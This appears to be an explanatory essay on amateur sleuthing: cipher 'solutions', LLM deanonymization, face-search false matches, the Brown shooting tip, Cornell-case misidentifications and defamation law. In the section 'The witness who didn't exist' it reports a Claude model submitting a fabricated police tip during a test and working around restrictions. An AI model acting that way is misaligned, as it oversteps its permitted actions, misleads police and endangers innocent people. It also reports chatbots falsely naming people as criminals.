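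This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because many other words could have worked. There are 36 ways to drop two letters from a nine-letter word, and two of the 5,040 column orders spell Marvin Merrill, because the two neighboring R's can swap places. A nine-letter word therefore has up to about one chance in 70 of working. If the reviewers would have been equally impressed by any of 30 such words connected with the two cases, the chance that at least one would work is up to about 35%. Oranchak found that "one girl" and "on a desk" give the same order without dropping any letters. Robinson also gives it if one O is dropped. That was the surname of Margolis's roommate, who Baber says was a wartime cryptographer, so it would probably have seemed significant too.

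Other evidence against Margolis has a similar problem. Supporters of the theory point to his medical training, which might explain how the killer cut up Short's body, and to a Japanese bayonet resembling a weapon the Zodiac used. But five of the 22 early suspects in Short's murder were doctors, and other men who fought in the Pacific could have brought home a similar bayonet. His drawing of a woman, labeled "Elizabeth", is more distinctive, but he made it 46 years after Short's death, and seeing the word "Zodiac" in it, as Baber does, depends on how one reads the shading.

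Most of the outside specialists Oranchak consulted were unconvinced. Klaus Schmeh, who writes about the history of codes, called the solution indistinguishable from coincidence. George Lasry, who led the team that deciphered letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, thinks Z13 is too short for any solution to have value. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who worked on the same letters, thought the reviewers' methods were legitimate and the coincidences very strong, but still saw Marvin Merrill as one of many possible answers. He suggested using the same scheme to look for some other relevant name, such as Giorgio's. This would be a good test, particularly if someone tried several hundred names chosen beforehand and counted how many produced an equally neat story.

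Such a test is possible because the reviewers published some of their work. fullbyte's *Zodiac Z13* describes a public notebook of code that rearranges the grid and checks whether a name's repeated letters fit. In February 2026 The Decipherist's *A Forensic Teardown of the Baber-Margolis Theory*, which favors another suspect, complained that Baber had never released the 71 million names or his rules for eliminating them. Without them, nobody else can check whether his procedure would have eliminated the other names that fit.

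The police have not endorsed the solution. Fox News reported that the Los Angeles police didn't immediately respond to its questions and that the FBI declined to comment, although Baber says he gave the FBI his results. Both cases were officially open in February 2026, and *The curious, unsolved case of "The Black Dahlia"* (McFarland, 2026) still described Short's murder as unsolved in September 2026. The FBI's refusal to comment doesn't mean it rejected the solution, since 13 symbols may be too few for anyone to confirm or refute a solution by cryptography. Baber also told Fox News that detectives had approached the suspect's family for DNA. If that is true and they have a reliable sample from the killer, a comparison could settle whether the suspect was the killer, which the cipher can't, because DNA doesn't depend on the grid or the keyword.

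### Naming the person behind an anonymous account

Amateurs more often want to find out who runs an anonymous account than to solve a cipher. A post that seems to show inside knowledge of a crime may contain hints about the writer's job, city and hobbies, and an LLM can compare these with thousands of profiles. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) measured how well this works as the number of profiles grows.

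Researchers took 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, removed names and links, and tried to match the profiles to the accounts again. Software converted each profile into numbers and found the 100 forum accounts with the most similar numbers. One LLM then picked the best candidate, and a stronger one estimated how likely the match was to be correct. The researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 90% of the system's matches were correct. The system found 68% of the people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55% in a pool of 89,000. Extending the trend to 100 million accounts gives about 27%.

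So accuracy doesn't have to fall as the pool grows if the tool gives fewer answers. This is better than the arithmetic at the start might suggest, because a long posting history contains many facts. In another experiment, the researchers matched people by the movies they discussed on different Reddit forums. At the same 90% accuracy, the system identified 3% of those who had mentioned one movie in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

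In a separate test, an LLM agent with web access named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per profile. These people had all publicly linked their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide. Even so, an amateur who posted every result would have named 25 wrong people.

All of those people had a profile to find, and a real target may not have one. Suppose a tool names the right person 55% of the time when the target is in the pool and a wrong one 5% of the time. When the target isn't in the pool, it names somebody 5% of the time. If every target is in the pool, 92% of its answers are right. If one target in ten is in the pool, 52% are right, and if one in 100 is, 10% are. The tool is the same in all three cases, and its user usually doesn't know which one applies. Lermen and colleagues found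 that a strict enough cutoff can deal with this. Even when only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system could keep its answers 90% accurate while finding about 9% of the people who could be found. But a user has to choose that cutoff, and someone who is sure the culprit is in the pool will be inclined to lower it.

### Faces in large databases

A face search compares one picture with every picture in a database, so a larger database means more comparisons. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the error rate per comparison stayed about the same when a face database grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The extra false matches come from the extra comparisons. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 10,000 photos should produce 0.1 false matches, and a search of 49 million should produce 490. Even at a rate of one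 in a billion, a search of the largest commercial collections, which hold more than 70 billion images, would produce about 70 false matches.

The error rate also differs between demographic groups. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites tests by the US government's standards institute, NIST, in which the rate of false matches varied between these groups by as much as 10 or 100 times.

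A person looking at the results may not catch the error, because a larger database contains better look-alikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 104 participants from the University of Notre Dame. Each participant learned a man's face by sorting photos of him from photos of similar men. A minute later they looked at six mugshots, one at a time, and said whether any of them showed him. In most lineups none did, because five were fillers and the sixth was an innocent man whom face-recognition software had ranked as most similar in a database.

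Participants picked the look-alike 8% of the time when he came from a database of 500 photos, 9% when he came from 5,000, and 20% when he came from about 24,000. The share who correctly said that the man they were looking for wasn't there fell from about 60% to 37.5%. In the lineups from the largest database, participants picked the look-alike more than twice as often as the average filler, so general carelessness can't explain the result.

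The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and its participants were students who had studied photos, which is unlike witnessing a robbery. The paper also concludes that larger databases made people more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence was higher for the largest database than for the middle one, but not significantly higher than for the smallest. Still, the main result fits the arithmetic well. A database of 24,000 photos is also tiny compared with those that police and commercial services search.

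Better software doesn't remove the problem. Argueta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a more accurate algorithm made the human examiner's job harder, because the wrong candidates it listed looked more like the right one. The Sedition Hunters avoided much of this problem by searching only faces filmed at the Capitol. An amateur who uploads a blurry still to a search engine covering the whole internet is searching nearly the largest pool available.

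### When the police make the same mistake

Professional investigators have arrested people on this kind of evidence. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a store, a theft he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had compared an image from the store's camera with 49 million photos. The software returned a ranked list of 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth, Williams. Only one person could be the thief, so at least 242 of the candidates were wrong, and all 243 may have been. Police then put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video picked him out.

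Her choice of Williams added almost no new evidence, because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video and she was judging that same resemblance. Even someone who had witnessed the crime would have this problem to some degree, since the search has already found the innocent person she is most likely to mistake for the culprit. Evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, such as his phone's location that day, could have exposed the mistake. Lineups work best when police already have some other reason to suspect the person they are testing.

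Porcha Woodruff, also of Detroit, was eight months pregnant when a robbery victim picked her photo from a lineup that followed a face search. The victim's description of the robber hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old Jacksonville man, called Nick in the story, whose wrongful arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court order that separated him from his daughter.

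An Indiana law, in force since 2026, addresses the error by barring police who use facial recognition to identify a suspect from holding a lineup unless they also have other evidence that the person committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a rule might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, and note that no federal law yet requires it. An amateur with a face-search subscription can search a larger pool than Michigan's police did, and isn't bound by Indiana's rule.

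## Sending a finding to the police or posting it in public

An amateur who finds a name through a face search, a chatbot or a chance encounter has to decide who will see it first. People chose differently after a gunman killed two students and wounded nine others at Brown University, in Providence, Rhode Island, on December 13, 2025. Two days later, a man whom police documents call John described a car on Reddit, and the car led police to the gunman, Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old former Brown graduate student. The same day, an account on X posted the name and photo of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown who had nothing to do with the attack.

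| December 2025 | The car | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 13 | At about 2:16 p.m. a camera films John with a masked man. The shooting begins shortly after 4 p.m. | |
| Monday 15 | Police open a tip line. John describes the car on Reddit. | An X account posts Kharbouch's name and photo. |
| Tuesday 16 | Somebody sends John's post to the tip line. | Kharbouch wakes to accusations and death threats. Rhode Island's attorney general plays down the rumor. |
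| Wednesday 17 | Police publish pictures of John, who comes forward that evening. Federal agents visit the office that rented out the car. | A US senator tells people speculating online to "just shut up". |
| Thursday 18 | Police obtain an arrest warrant and find Neves Valente's body. | |
| Friday 19 | | The X account denies having accused Kharbouch. |

Most of the dates for the car come from the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026), which largely matches the affidavit detectives wrote for their warrant.

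### What John saw and how police checked it

About two hours before the shooting, John noticed the shooter, who was wearing a mask, in a bathroom of the engineering building because his clothes were too thin for the weather. John came across him again a few blocks away. Gizmodo's *How a Reddit Post Helped Find the Brown University Shooting Suspect* quotes the affidavit on what followed. The man walked up to a sedan with a Florida plate, and its lights came on as if he had unlocked it. He saw John, turned around and left. John looked into the car, caught up with the man and, from about two feet away, asked why he was circling the block.

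On Monday the FBI released pictures of the suspect, which reached r/Providence, a Reddit forum about the city. John wrote there that police needed to look into a gray Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental", and said exactly where the man had parked it. Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he had. In their report, police credited somebody else, an anonymous person who sent them the Reddit post.

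Police could test the post because it contained something they hadn't published. None of the videos they had released showed a Nissan or a Florida plate. When investigators went back through their footage, they found a gray-blue Nissan sedan. They also had video of the suspect with another man on that street, which matched John's story. If John had described only what was already on the news, his post could have come from somebody who had seen nothing.

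John learned about the plate by walking up to the car, without using AI. AI helped afterward, through more than 70 street cameras run by the company Flock Safety, whose software reads license plates and recognizes a car's make, color and damage. *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that these cameras were of little use before the tip. They don't search for people, and the gunman's mask had defeated facial recognition. But they had recorded his car at least 14 times. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for Criminal Complaint* (Ferrara, 2025), an FBI agent's sworn statement, dates the sightings about a mile from campus to between December 1 and 12. The pictures were in the system before the shooting, but nobody knew which car to look for until John's tip.

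Some invented numbers show how much the description helped. If the cameras had recorded 200,000 different cars, and one in 100 was a gray Nissan and one in 200 came from Florida, about ten cars would fit both facts, few enough for police to check one at a time.

The plate led to a rental record in Neves Valente's name. The rental company's video showed him in November in the same two-tone jacket that the suspect wore on the day of the shooting, and his DNA later matched DNA on the ballistic evidence. These are separate sources, so they corroborate the lead in a way that more Reddit posts could not have. A $95 credit card payment, not the cameras, pointed investigators to a storage facility in Salem, New Hampshire, a state where Flock has no cameras. They found the Nissan outside and his body in an empty unit.

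The attorney general, Peter Neronha, said John "blew this case right open", and the record mostly supports him. Massachusetts police had separately detected a Nissan Sentra near the home of Nuno Loureiro, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 16 minutes after he was shot on Monday evening, but its Maine plate was invalid, so they couldn't get a name from it. Neves Valente, whom police also hold responsible for Loureiro's death, had probably been dead for days when they found him, so the tip didn't prevent another attack. A direct call from John on Monday probably wouldn't have saved Loureiro either, since he was shot that evening and tracing the car took longer than that.

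John was a witness as much as an investigator, which limits what we can conclude about amateurs from his success. Nobody who had stayed at home could have supplied that lead, with or without a chatbot. The forum's members did help, though, by encouraging him and probably by passing on his post.

### The case against Kharbouch

The accusers on X had a police picture of the suspect and public material about a student, Kharbouch. In *Brown University shooting*, Cercone (2025) describes how the account @0hour1 put photos of the two men side by side and drew hundreds of thousands of views. Others claimed that Kharbouch's gait matched the suspect's, or falsely said that police had named him. Cercone doesn't report that anyone used AI for this.

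Police also used gait, but for the narrower task of deciding whether clips of an unknown man from several cameras on the same day all showed one person. That judgment was also subjective, but a mistake would have made the man's route wrong without accusing anyone. An FBI analysis estimated his height at between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 9, which fits a large share of men.

Neves Valente went on leave from Brown in 2001 and formally withdrew in 2003. A search among current students therefore could not have found him, and any student who resembled the picture was a false match.

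Accusers then noticed that web pages mentioning Kharbouch had disappeared from Brown's site. The conservative influencers Benny Johnson and Laura Loomer pointed this out to their millions of followers, and End Wokeness, an account with nearly four million, asked why the university had scrubbed them. Brown later said that it sometimes takes such steps to protect people from doxing. It isn't clear when the pages came down, but if they came down because of the accusations, the accusers were citing the effect of their own posts as evidence. If a university would remove the pages of nine in ten students who faced such a campaign, guilty or not, the removal is no evidence of whether a particular student is guilty.

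The commentator Jack Posobiec wrote that a source had told him Providence police were looking into the student. Kharbouch's lawyers say they did answer questions from law enforcement about where he had been that day. So Posobiec's claim may have been accurate, but the online accusations may have prompted the inquiry, because police have to look into someone whom thousands of people are accusing. In that case, readers who took the inquiry as a sign of guilt were counting the same rumor twice.

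Police could check where Kharbouch was at 4 p.m., but people reading about him on X could only look at two photos and form an opinion. No fact about noses or walking styles would have settled the question. Footage showing no such car could have disproved John's claim within an hour.

First-hand observations can also be wrong. John thought the man's accent was Hispanic, but Neves Valente was Portuguese. If John had posted about a Hispanic man instead of a gray Nissan, his sincere report could have put the wrong people under suspicion. Describing the car was safer because police could look it up, and if he had the wrong car, its driver would have faced a police check and perhaps some unpleasant attention in the street. Someone wrongly named as a suspect would find the accusation much harder to escape.

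Kharbouch called the experience "an unimaginable nightmare" in a statement his lawyers released. After police named Neves Valente, some of the prominent accounts acknowledged, with little apology, that Kharbouch wasn't the suspect. "I never said it was you," @0hour1 wrote, adding that Kharbouch had fitted the description "based on YouTube videos for tips".

### What moderators can do

O'Brien reports that harmful accusations were largely absent from r/Providence that week, and attributes this partly to its volunteer moderators. The chief moderator, who had been on Reddit for about 15 years, remembered how its users wrongly accused Sunil Tripathi after the Boston Marathon bombing, and said the forum was wary of anything resembling a witch hunt. Liza Potts, a Michigan State University professor who studied the online response in Boston, said Reddit was "getting it right more than not" compared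 with the other places she studies.

The Boston crowd was also on Reddit, so the site can't be the explanation. The Boston forum had moderators too, but it existed only to find the bombers, so its members had little to do except propose suspects. People join r/Providence because they live there. Some of them had walked down the streets in the FBI's pictures, and they would still be using the forum after the case was over. In an open feed like X's, posts spread from account to account with no volunteer moderator to remove them, and a large account has little reason to take down a post that is drawing views.

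Moderators can also be too strict. If r/Providence had required a source link for everything, as Bellingcat's Epstein channel does, moderators would have removed John's post, since he had nothing to link to. A rule that forbids naming or picturing a suspect, but allows people to describe what they saw, would have allowed John's post but not the ones about Kharbouch. Some risk would have remained, because readers might have wrongly suspected a family on vacation in a gray rental car with Florida plates.

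None of this is a measurement. O'Brien doesn't say how many posts the moderators removed, and r/Providence has a much smaller audience than the accounts that went after Kharbouch. A fair comparison would require knowing how many accusations users tried to post in each place and how long each one stayed up.

### When the tip line fills up

If everyone had sent their theories to the tip line and posted nothing, Kharbouch would probably have received a visit from a detective but no death threats. Suppose amateurs come up with 20 names, one of them correct, and police need half an hour to check each. Police could check all 20 privately in ten hours, whereas posting the names would expose 19 innocent people to public suspicion.

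But the time spent checking tips adds up. Providence police reported receiving "a large number of tips" without saying how many. They logged the tips in an FBI-run system that assigned each one to a team and recorded the result. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had told speculators to shut up, worried that nonsense could jam the lines. After the case ended, Darnell Weaver, the head of the state police, said the "endless barrage" of rumors, leaks and clickbait hadn't helped.

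A backlog builds up quickly once tips arrive faster than people can check them. If 20 investigators each check 20 tips a day, they can keep up with 400. If 600 arrive, the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 1,000 after five days, which is two and a half days' work. A decisive tip at the back of that queue would be read too late to be much use. There may have been a similar delay in Providence. The police report says the tip line received John's post on Tuesday, while Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* says investigators saw it on Wednesday. One date may be wrong, or the post may have waited a day for someone to read it.

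Police can shorten the wait by checking the most testable tips first. A tip that names a car, a street and a time takes a few minutes to compare with footage, while checking "he looks like my neighbor" may take an afternoon. A chatbot could help a witness by asking what she saw herself, when and where, and by keeping her guesses separate. But chatbots also make it easier to write a long, confident tip based on nothing, and a detective then has to work out whether the tip has any basis.

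### The witness who didn't exist

During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to Philadelphia police from a witness who didn't exist. No amateur was involved. The tip mentioned "someone matching the description", but the page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

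ABC News noted that officials didn't explain why their system marked the tip as spam. One possible reason is that the model left the name and contact fields blank, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports. If that is why, the filter could miss the next such tip, since an AI agent could easily fill in a name. A filter that discards tips without contact details would also lose useful ones, such as the anonymous tip that sent Providence police John's post.

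Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it in October. Police called the delay "unacceptable". They probably could not have discovered the tip's origin themselves, because a short, vague message from a person would look much the same. Nobody knows how many other automated tips are in police databases. Anthropic had records of what its model did and reviewed them, but an amateur whose agent sends a tip overnight may never check.

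Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behavior, and says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for a message that no detective read. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the Philadelphia tip well, because Claude's instructions didn't restrict it from submitting forms. Someone who tells an agent to "help with this case" will usually give it fewer instructions than Anthropic did. After the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. But ordinary users' agents need that access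 to be useful.

Holding back details, as Providence police did, is a good defense against invented tips, though enough of them would weaken it. Suppose an LLM writes tips that each describe a random car, and one in five of the cars is gray, one in 15 is a Nissan and one in 60 has Florida plates. One tip in 4,500 would match John's description by chance. If police receive a few hundred invented tips, a match is strong evidence that the sender saw something, but with 45,000 they should expect about ten false matches. John also gave the exact spot where the car stood, and checking for that would rule out nearly all of them. But a detail stops working as a test once it is public, and after John posted his, anyone could have claimed to remember a gray Nissan.

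### When the police are the wrong address

Reporting a finding through official channels helps only if someone there acts on it. The FBI took a report about Jeffrey Epstein in 1996, the earliest known red flag about him according to the Associated Press, but prosecutors first charged him ten years later. Ash Ghaemi can't get the police to hand over the files on his mother's disappearance. In cases like these, the authorities may not act on a private tip, while a public post at least leaves a record that other people can find.

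John's post supports this argument. He said he had contacted the FBI, but the police report describes a stranger forwarding his public post. If his call was lost or still in a queue, the post got the lead to the police anyway. Gizmodo also points out that he might never have gone to the authorities if the forum hadn't encouraged him.

The argument for posting in public is stronger when the institution that would receive the evidence is under suspicion. A bystander who had filmed a federal agent shooting someone in Minneapolis had good reason not to give the only copy to the federal government. It would have made little sense to send evidence about a Russian missile launcher to Russia's defense ministry, and the official investigators in the MH17 case benefited from work that volunteers had published. When files disappeared from the Justice Department's Epstein library, people could prove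 it because others had kept copies outside the department's control.

Police can also expose innocent people. On the Wednesday after the Brown shooting, they published pictures of John with the suspect to find out who John was. He came forward within hours, but by then the pictures had reached a large, angry audience that had already picked out one wrong person.

These cases justify publishing evidence much more often than they justify publishing a private person's name. The bystanders' videos showed what agents did in public while on duty. Bellingcat published the missile launcher's route and gave most of its research on the brigade's soldiers to the official investigators. The BBC listener who found the email about Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor used a third channel, a newsroom, which could check the document, ask him for comment and decide whether the story was in the public interest. Newsrooms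 also have full inboxes, and they sometimes make mistakes.

People who send tips to the police usually hear nothing back, whether the police have discarded the tip or are investigating it, so silence doesn't show that a tip is being ignored. Computer security researchers partly solve this problem by setting a deadline. They commonly report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish it if the maker hasn't repaired it after a fixed period, often 90 days. An amateur could handle evidence of official misconduct the same way. A deadline works much less well for a suspect's name, because 90 days of silence doesn't make the name more likely to be right.

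## What happens to people wrongly accused, and their legal remedies

A person wrongly named by an amateur investigator may get threats for weeks, even if the post is quickly deleted. A recent example began in September 2026, when a former student known in court as Jane Doe sued Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and seven members of the Chi Phi fraternity. She alleged that men had drugged and raped her at the fraternity house in October 2024. Online sleuths searched for the seven members and for Doe.

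All seven deny wrongdoing, and prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by October 20, according to ABC News' *Former Cornell fraternity president dropped from Jane Doe lawsuit* (2026). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is investigating as special prosecutor. ABC News' *Cornell University student named in Jane Doe's civil suit* (2026) reports that on October 23 one defendant asked the judge to dismiss the claims against him, arguing in part that the one-year limit for suing had passed. Four more of the accused men have since joined a co-defendant's petition to remove James from the case, according to Global News' *4 accused in Cornell rape case join bid to oust Letitia James*.

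### Men with the same name

One of the accused has a common name. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) describes an engineering graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania who has the same name but never attended Cornell. Strangers found his cellphone number, threatened his friends and family, and put his face in angry videos. Another man with the name did attend Cornell but graduated four years before the alleged attack. The match on both name and university probably convinced people who never checked the year. A third man had to explain that he was Indonesian. People with names like those of the other six accused also complained of threats, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026).

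Somebody mistakenly added a Marine Corps sergeant's home address to court documents because he shares a name with one of the accused. His mother said the family received calls and texts in the middle of the night, and that people threw garbage into their yard. One message read "Rope is cheap and gravity is free." When the family told callers they had the wrong person, the callers accused them of lying. The judge sealed several documents and condemned "internet vigilantism", but she couldn't recall the copies people had already made.

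Other people were accused because they belonged to a group. A Facebook post showed pictures of fraternity members and claimed that 50 more people "knew what was happening and did NOTHING". Some of the people pictured in such posts had graduated before October 2024. Their lawyer, Adam Ford, wrote to Cornell that they were getting death threats and that employers and universities had acted against most of them, in some cases by putting them on leave. Ford was writing on behalf of his clients, but his account is specific. He asked Cornell for letters confirming that they weren't involved.

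Doe's lawyer, Thomas Giuffra, said she had received death threats and that someone had made a false report that sent armed police to her home. Social media users had also misidentified at least three other women as Doe.

Neither AFP nor Wallack and colleagues attribute any of these mistakes to AI. A person can make them just by searching for a name on LinkedIn. Some of the sleuths may have used a chatbot with web search, which would be a natural way to look for someone with few verified details online, but nobody has shown that they did.

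The lawsuit itself wrongly identified a former fraternity president as the chapter's president at the time of the alleged attack, though it never accused him of taking part. On October 20 the lawyers for all the parties agreed to drop him from the case permanently. He got a correction in an official record because he had a lawyer, a judge and an opponent with a known address, none of which the man in Indonesia had.

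### Relatives whom police had cleared

After 84-year-old Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her Arizona home in early 2026, investigators cleared her family, but people online went on accusing her relatives for weeks. Others confronted a schoolteacher at home. X users had asked Grok to invent a face for the masked figure at Guthrie's door, but no one needed AI to suspect the family, because many people suspect relatives first when someone vanishes from her own house.

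A reader might think there is a 30% chance that a relative did it, and that police clear 95% of innocent relatives and 5% of guilty ones. Once police clear the family, the reader's estimate should fall to 0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 2%. But a reader who believes police would say the same thing either way, perhaps to put the culprit at ease, stays at 30%. Accusers in such cases often already distrust the police, so an official statement clearing the family has the least effect on the people making the threats.

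The rumor about Sunil Tripathi after the Boston bombing ended within hours because the authorities named the real bombers. Guthrie's relatives had only a statement that they weren't suspects. It didn't identify who had taken her, and the crowd still wanted to know.

### Threats, work, home and search results

A wrongly accused person can get hundreds of threats even if nearly everyone who sees the accusation behaves well. If two million people see a post and one in 10,000 sends a threat, the person gets 200. Most of the senders will never do anything more, but the recipient can't tell which ones might. This is probably why people describe being afraid at home. The Penn student worried that someone would find his address, and the Marine's mother said her family had trouble sleeping.

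When wrongly accused people lose work, it tends to be because their employer is cautious. A manager who gets 50 emails about an employee may put him on leave to stop the emails, without believing any of them. The leave then looks to outsiders like a finding of guilt.

The harm from search results lasts longest. At least two websites list the names and photos of the accused men in the Cornell case, and anyone who looks up their namesakes for a job or a date will find those pages. Two of the namesakes put disclaimers in their online profiles, but this adds to the problem because their own pages now mention Cornell too. A chatbot that reads those pages a year from now could mix up the men again.

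False identifications can also harm people who merely share a name with the person a crowd claims to have identified. A Missouri gun-shop owner received threats after a crowd invented a face for a masked immigration agent in Minneapolis and gave the agent the owner's name.

### Whether corrections reach the people who saw the accusation

Sarita Schoenebeck, a University of Michigan professor who studies online harassment, told Wallack and colleagues that "corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claims". In the count of tweets about Tripathi, there were roughly five false ones for every correction. This fits her claim, although the count measured posts and not readers.

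In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (2018), Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks of false stories almost never reached the people who had read those stories. These readers may not have been avoiding corrections, since someone who has read a false story has no particular reason to visit a fact-checking site that day.

Attaching the correction to the post works better, if it comes early. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, compared X posts that received a user-written correction with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by nearly half after the note appeared, but by only about an eighth over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing happened before the note. The first few hours therefore matter most to someone wrongly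 accused in a post.

A false accusation may harm someone's reputation even among people who accept the correction. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) gave participants a damaging false claim about a political candidate and immediately corrected it. They believed the correction but still thought worse of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim. The candidates were fictional, and a real accusation of murder might have a stronger or weaker effect. But the finding fits the accounts of many wrongly accused people, who say acquaintances treat them differently despite knowing they are innocent.

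Chatbots could help by giving the correction to anyone who asks about the accused person, even months later, so that people don't have to find a fact-check themselves. But they can also revive forgotten accusations.

### Suing the person who made the accusation

In the United States, the main remedy is a defamation suit. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant was at fault in communicating a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to someone else, and usually that the statement caused harm. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

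Defamation law doesn't cover much of what happened in the Cornell case. A threat sent only to its target isn't defamation, because nobody else reads it. It may be a crime, which is up to police and prosecutors. The Straits Times reports that one of the namesakes has turned to a lawyer because a woman put his parents' address and his phone number online. The number was really his, so a defamation suit would have to rest on the false claim that he was the accused man. The law also protects statements in court filings almost completely, so that people can bring claims without fear of being sued for them.

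The United States has no general law against posting someone's private details, although some states forbid it when the purpose is to harass. Jairaj (2026, *Judge warns that the public's search for Cornell Jane Doe's identity*) writes that efforts to uncover Doe's identity now carry the risk of federal prosecution. This seems too broad. A state judge gave the warning on October 23, the day she ruled that Doe could stay anonymous, a decision that CBS News also reports in *Judge allows Jane Doe to remain anonymous*. Merely looking for a name generally isn't a crime, but federal law does punish interstate threats and stalking, and many of the messages in this case could qualify.

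Rebecca Scofield, who chaired the University of Idaho's history department, won the clearest victory over an online accuser. After four of the university's students were stabbed to death in November 2022, Ashley Guillard, a TikTok user in Texas, posted videos saying that Scofield had ordered the killings after a relationship with one of the victims. Guillard relied on tarot cards, not AI. Scofield had never met the students and was out of state that night. Her lawyers sent two letters demanding that Guillard stop, but Guillard kept posting. Scofield sued in December 2022. Nine days later, police arrested Bryan Kohberger, who pleaded guilty to the murders in 2025.

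In June 2024 a federal judge ruled that Guillard had defamed Scofield, leaving only the damages for a jury to decide. The jury reportedly awarded Scofield $10 million in early 2026.

Scofield's case was about as strong as such cases get, because the one main accuser used her own name, ignored written warnings and had no evidence that a court could consider. Even so, it took more than three years, and winning a judgment doesn't guarantee payment. Under US federal law, an ordinary creditor can take at most a quarter of someone's wages. At that rate, a person who takes home $40,000 a year would need 1,000 years to pay $10 million, without interest. Texas generally doesn't let creditors take wages for this kind of debt at all.

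A crowd of accusers is harder to sue. The plaintiff first has to identify them, which may require a court order to the platform, and courts usually demand some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The account may belong to someone abroad. In many states, including New York, the plaintiff has only a year to sue for defamation. Most states also let a defendant get a weak suit over public speech thrown out early and recover legal fees, which is a risk for a plaintiff without savings.

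A wrongly accused person usually cannot successfully sue people who merely shared the accusation online. Under Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, no "provider or user" of an online service counts as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects individual users as well as platforms, though discussions of the law usually focus on platforms. In 2006 California's supreme court held that the law protected a woman who had reposted another person's article. It does not protect false statements that users add in their own words.

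The practical targets for a lawsuit are newspapers, broadcasters and influencers with money. Two young runners sued the New York Post for putting them on its front page after the Boston bombing and settled in 2014, but the thousands of people who circulated their pictures paid nothing.

### Whether damages deter

Suppose an accuser has only $20,000 to lose and a one in 1,000 chance of being sued successfully. His expected cost is $20, and an account with a million followers can probably earn more than that from a single popular post. A successful suit would have to be far more likely to change his behavior. Larger damages wouldn't help, since he couldn't pay them.

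Legal remedies may deter people with something to lose, such as a reporter, or a homeowner who reads about Scofield's award. They work less well on someone whose income depends on the accusations. Courts ordered the broadcaster Alex Jones to pay more than $1 billion for claiming that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax and that the grieving parents were actors. By the end of 2025 the families had collected little of it and Jones was still broadcasting.

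A fast, cheap remedy would probably prevent more harm than a large, slow one. For example, a wrongly accused schoolteacher would benefit more if a platform removed their name within an hour than if they won a court verdict years later.

### Suing the company behind the chatbot

AI companies solve two of the plaintiff's problems, since everyone knows who they are and they can pay. The difficulty is fault.

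The best-known ruling concerns Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon worked out that this was untrue and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the signs that it couldn't read the document.
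- Walters hadn't shown fault. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained, and nobody there knew about this statement.
- Walters had suffered no harm, because the only reader didn't believe it.

The third ground is easy to accept, but the first two would worry someone in the position of Michael Mallinson, whom Grok called the alleged shooter of Charlie Kirk in public replies. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes carries less weight when the same answer cites three news organizations and many people who never asked the question read it. His harm would be easier to prove, but fault would still be difficult, because a company doesn't know what is in any one of the millions of answers its model writes each day. Nearly every company will win if a plaintiff must show that someone there doubted the statement.

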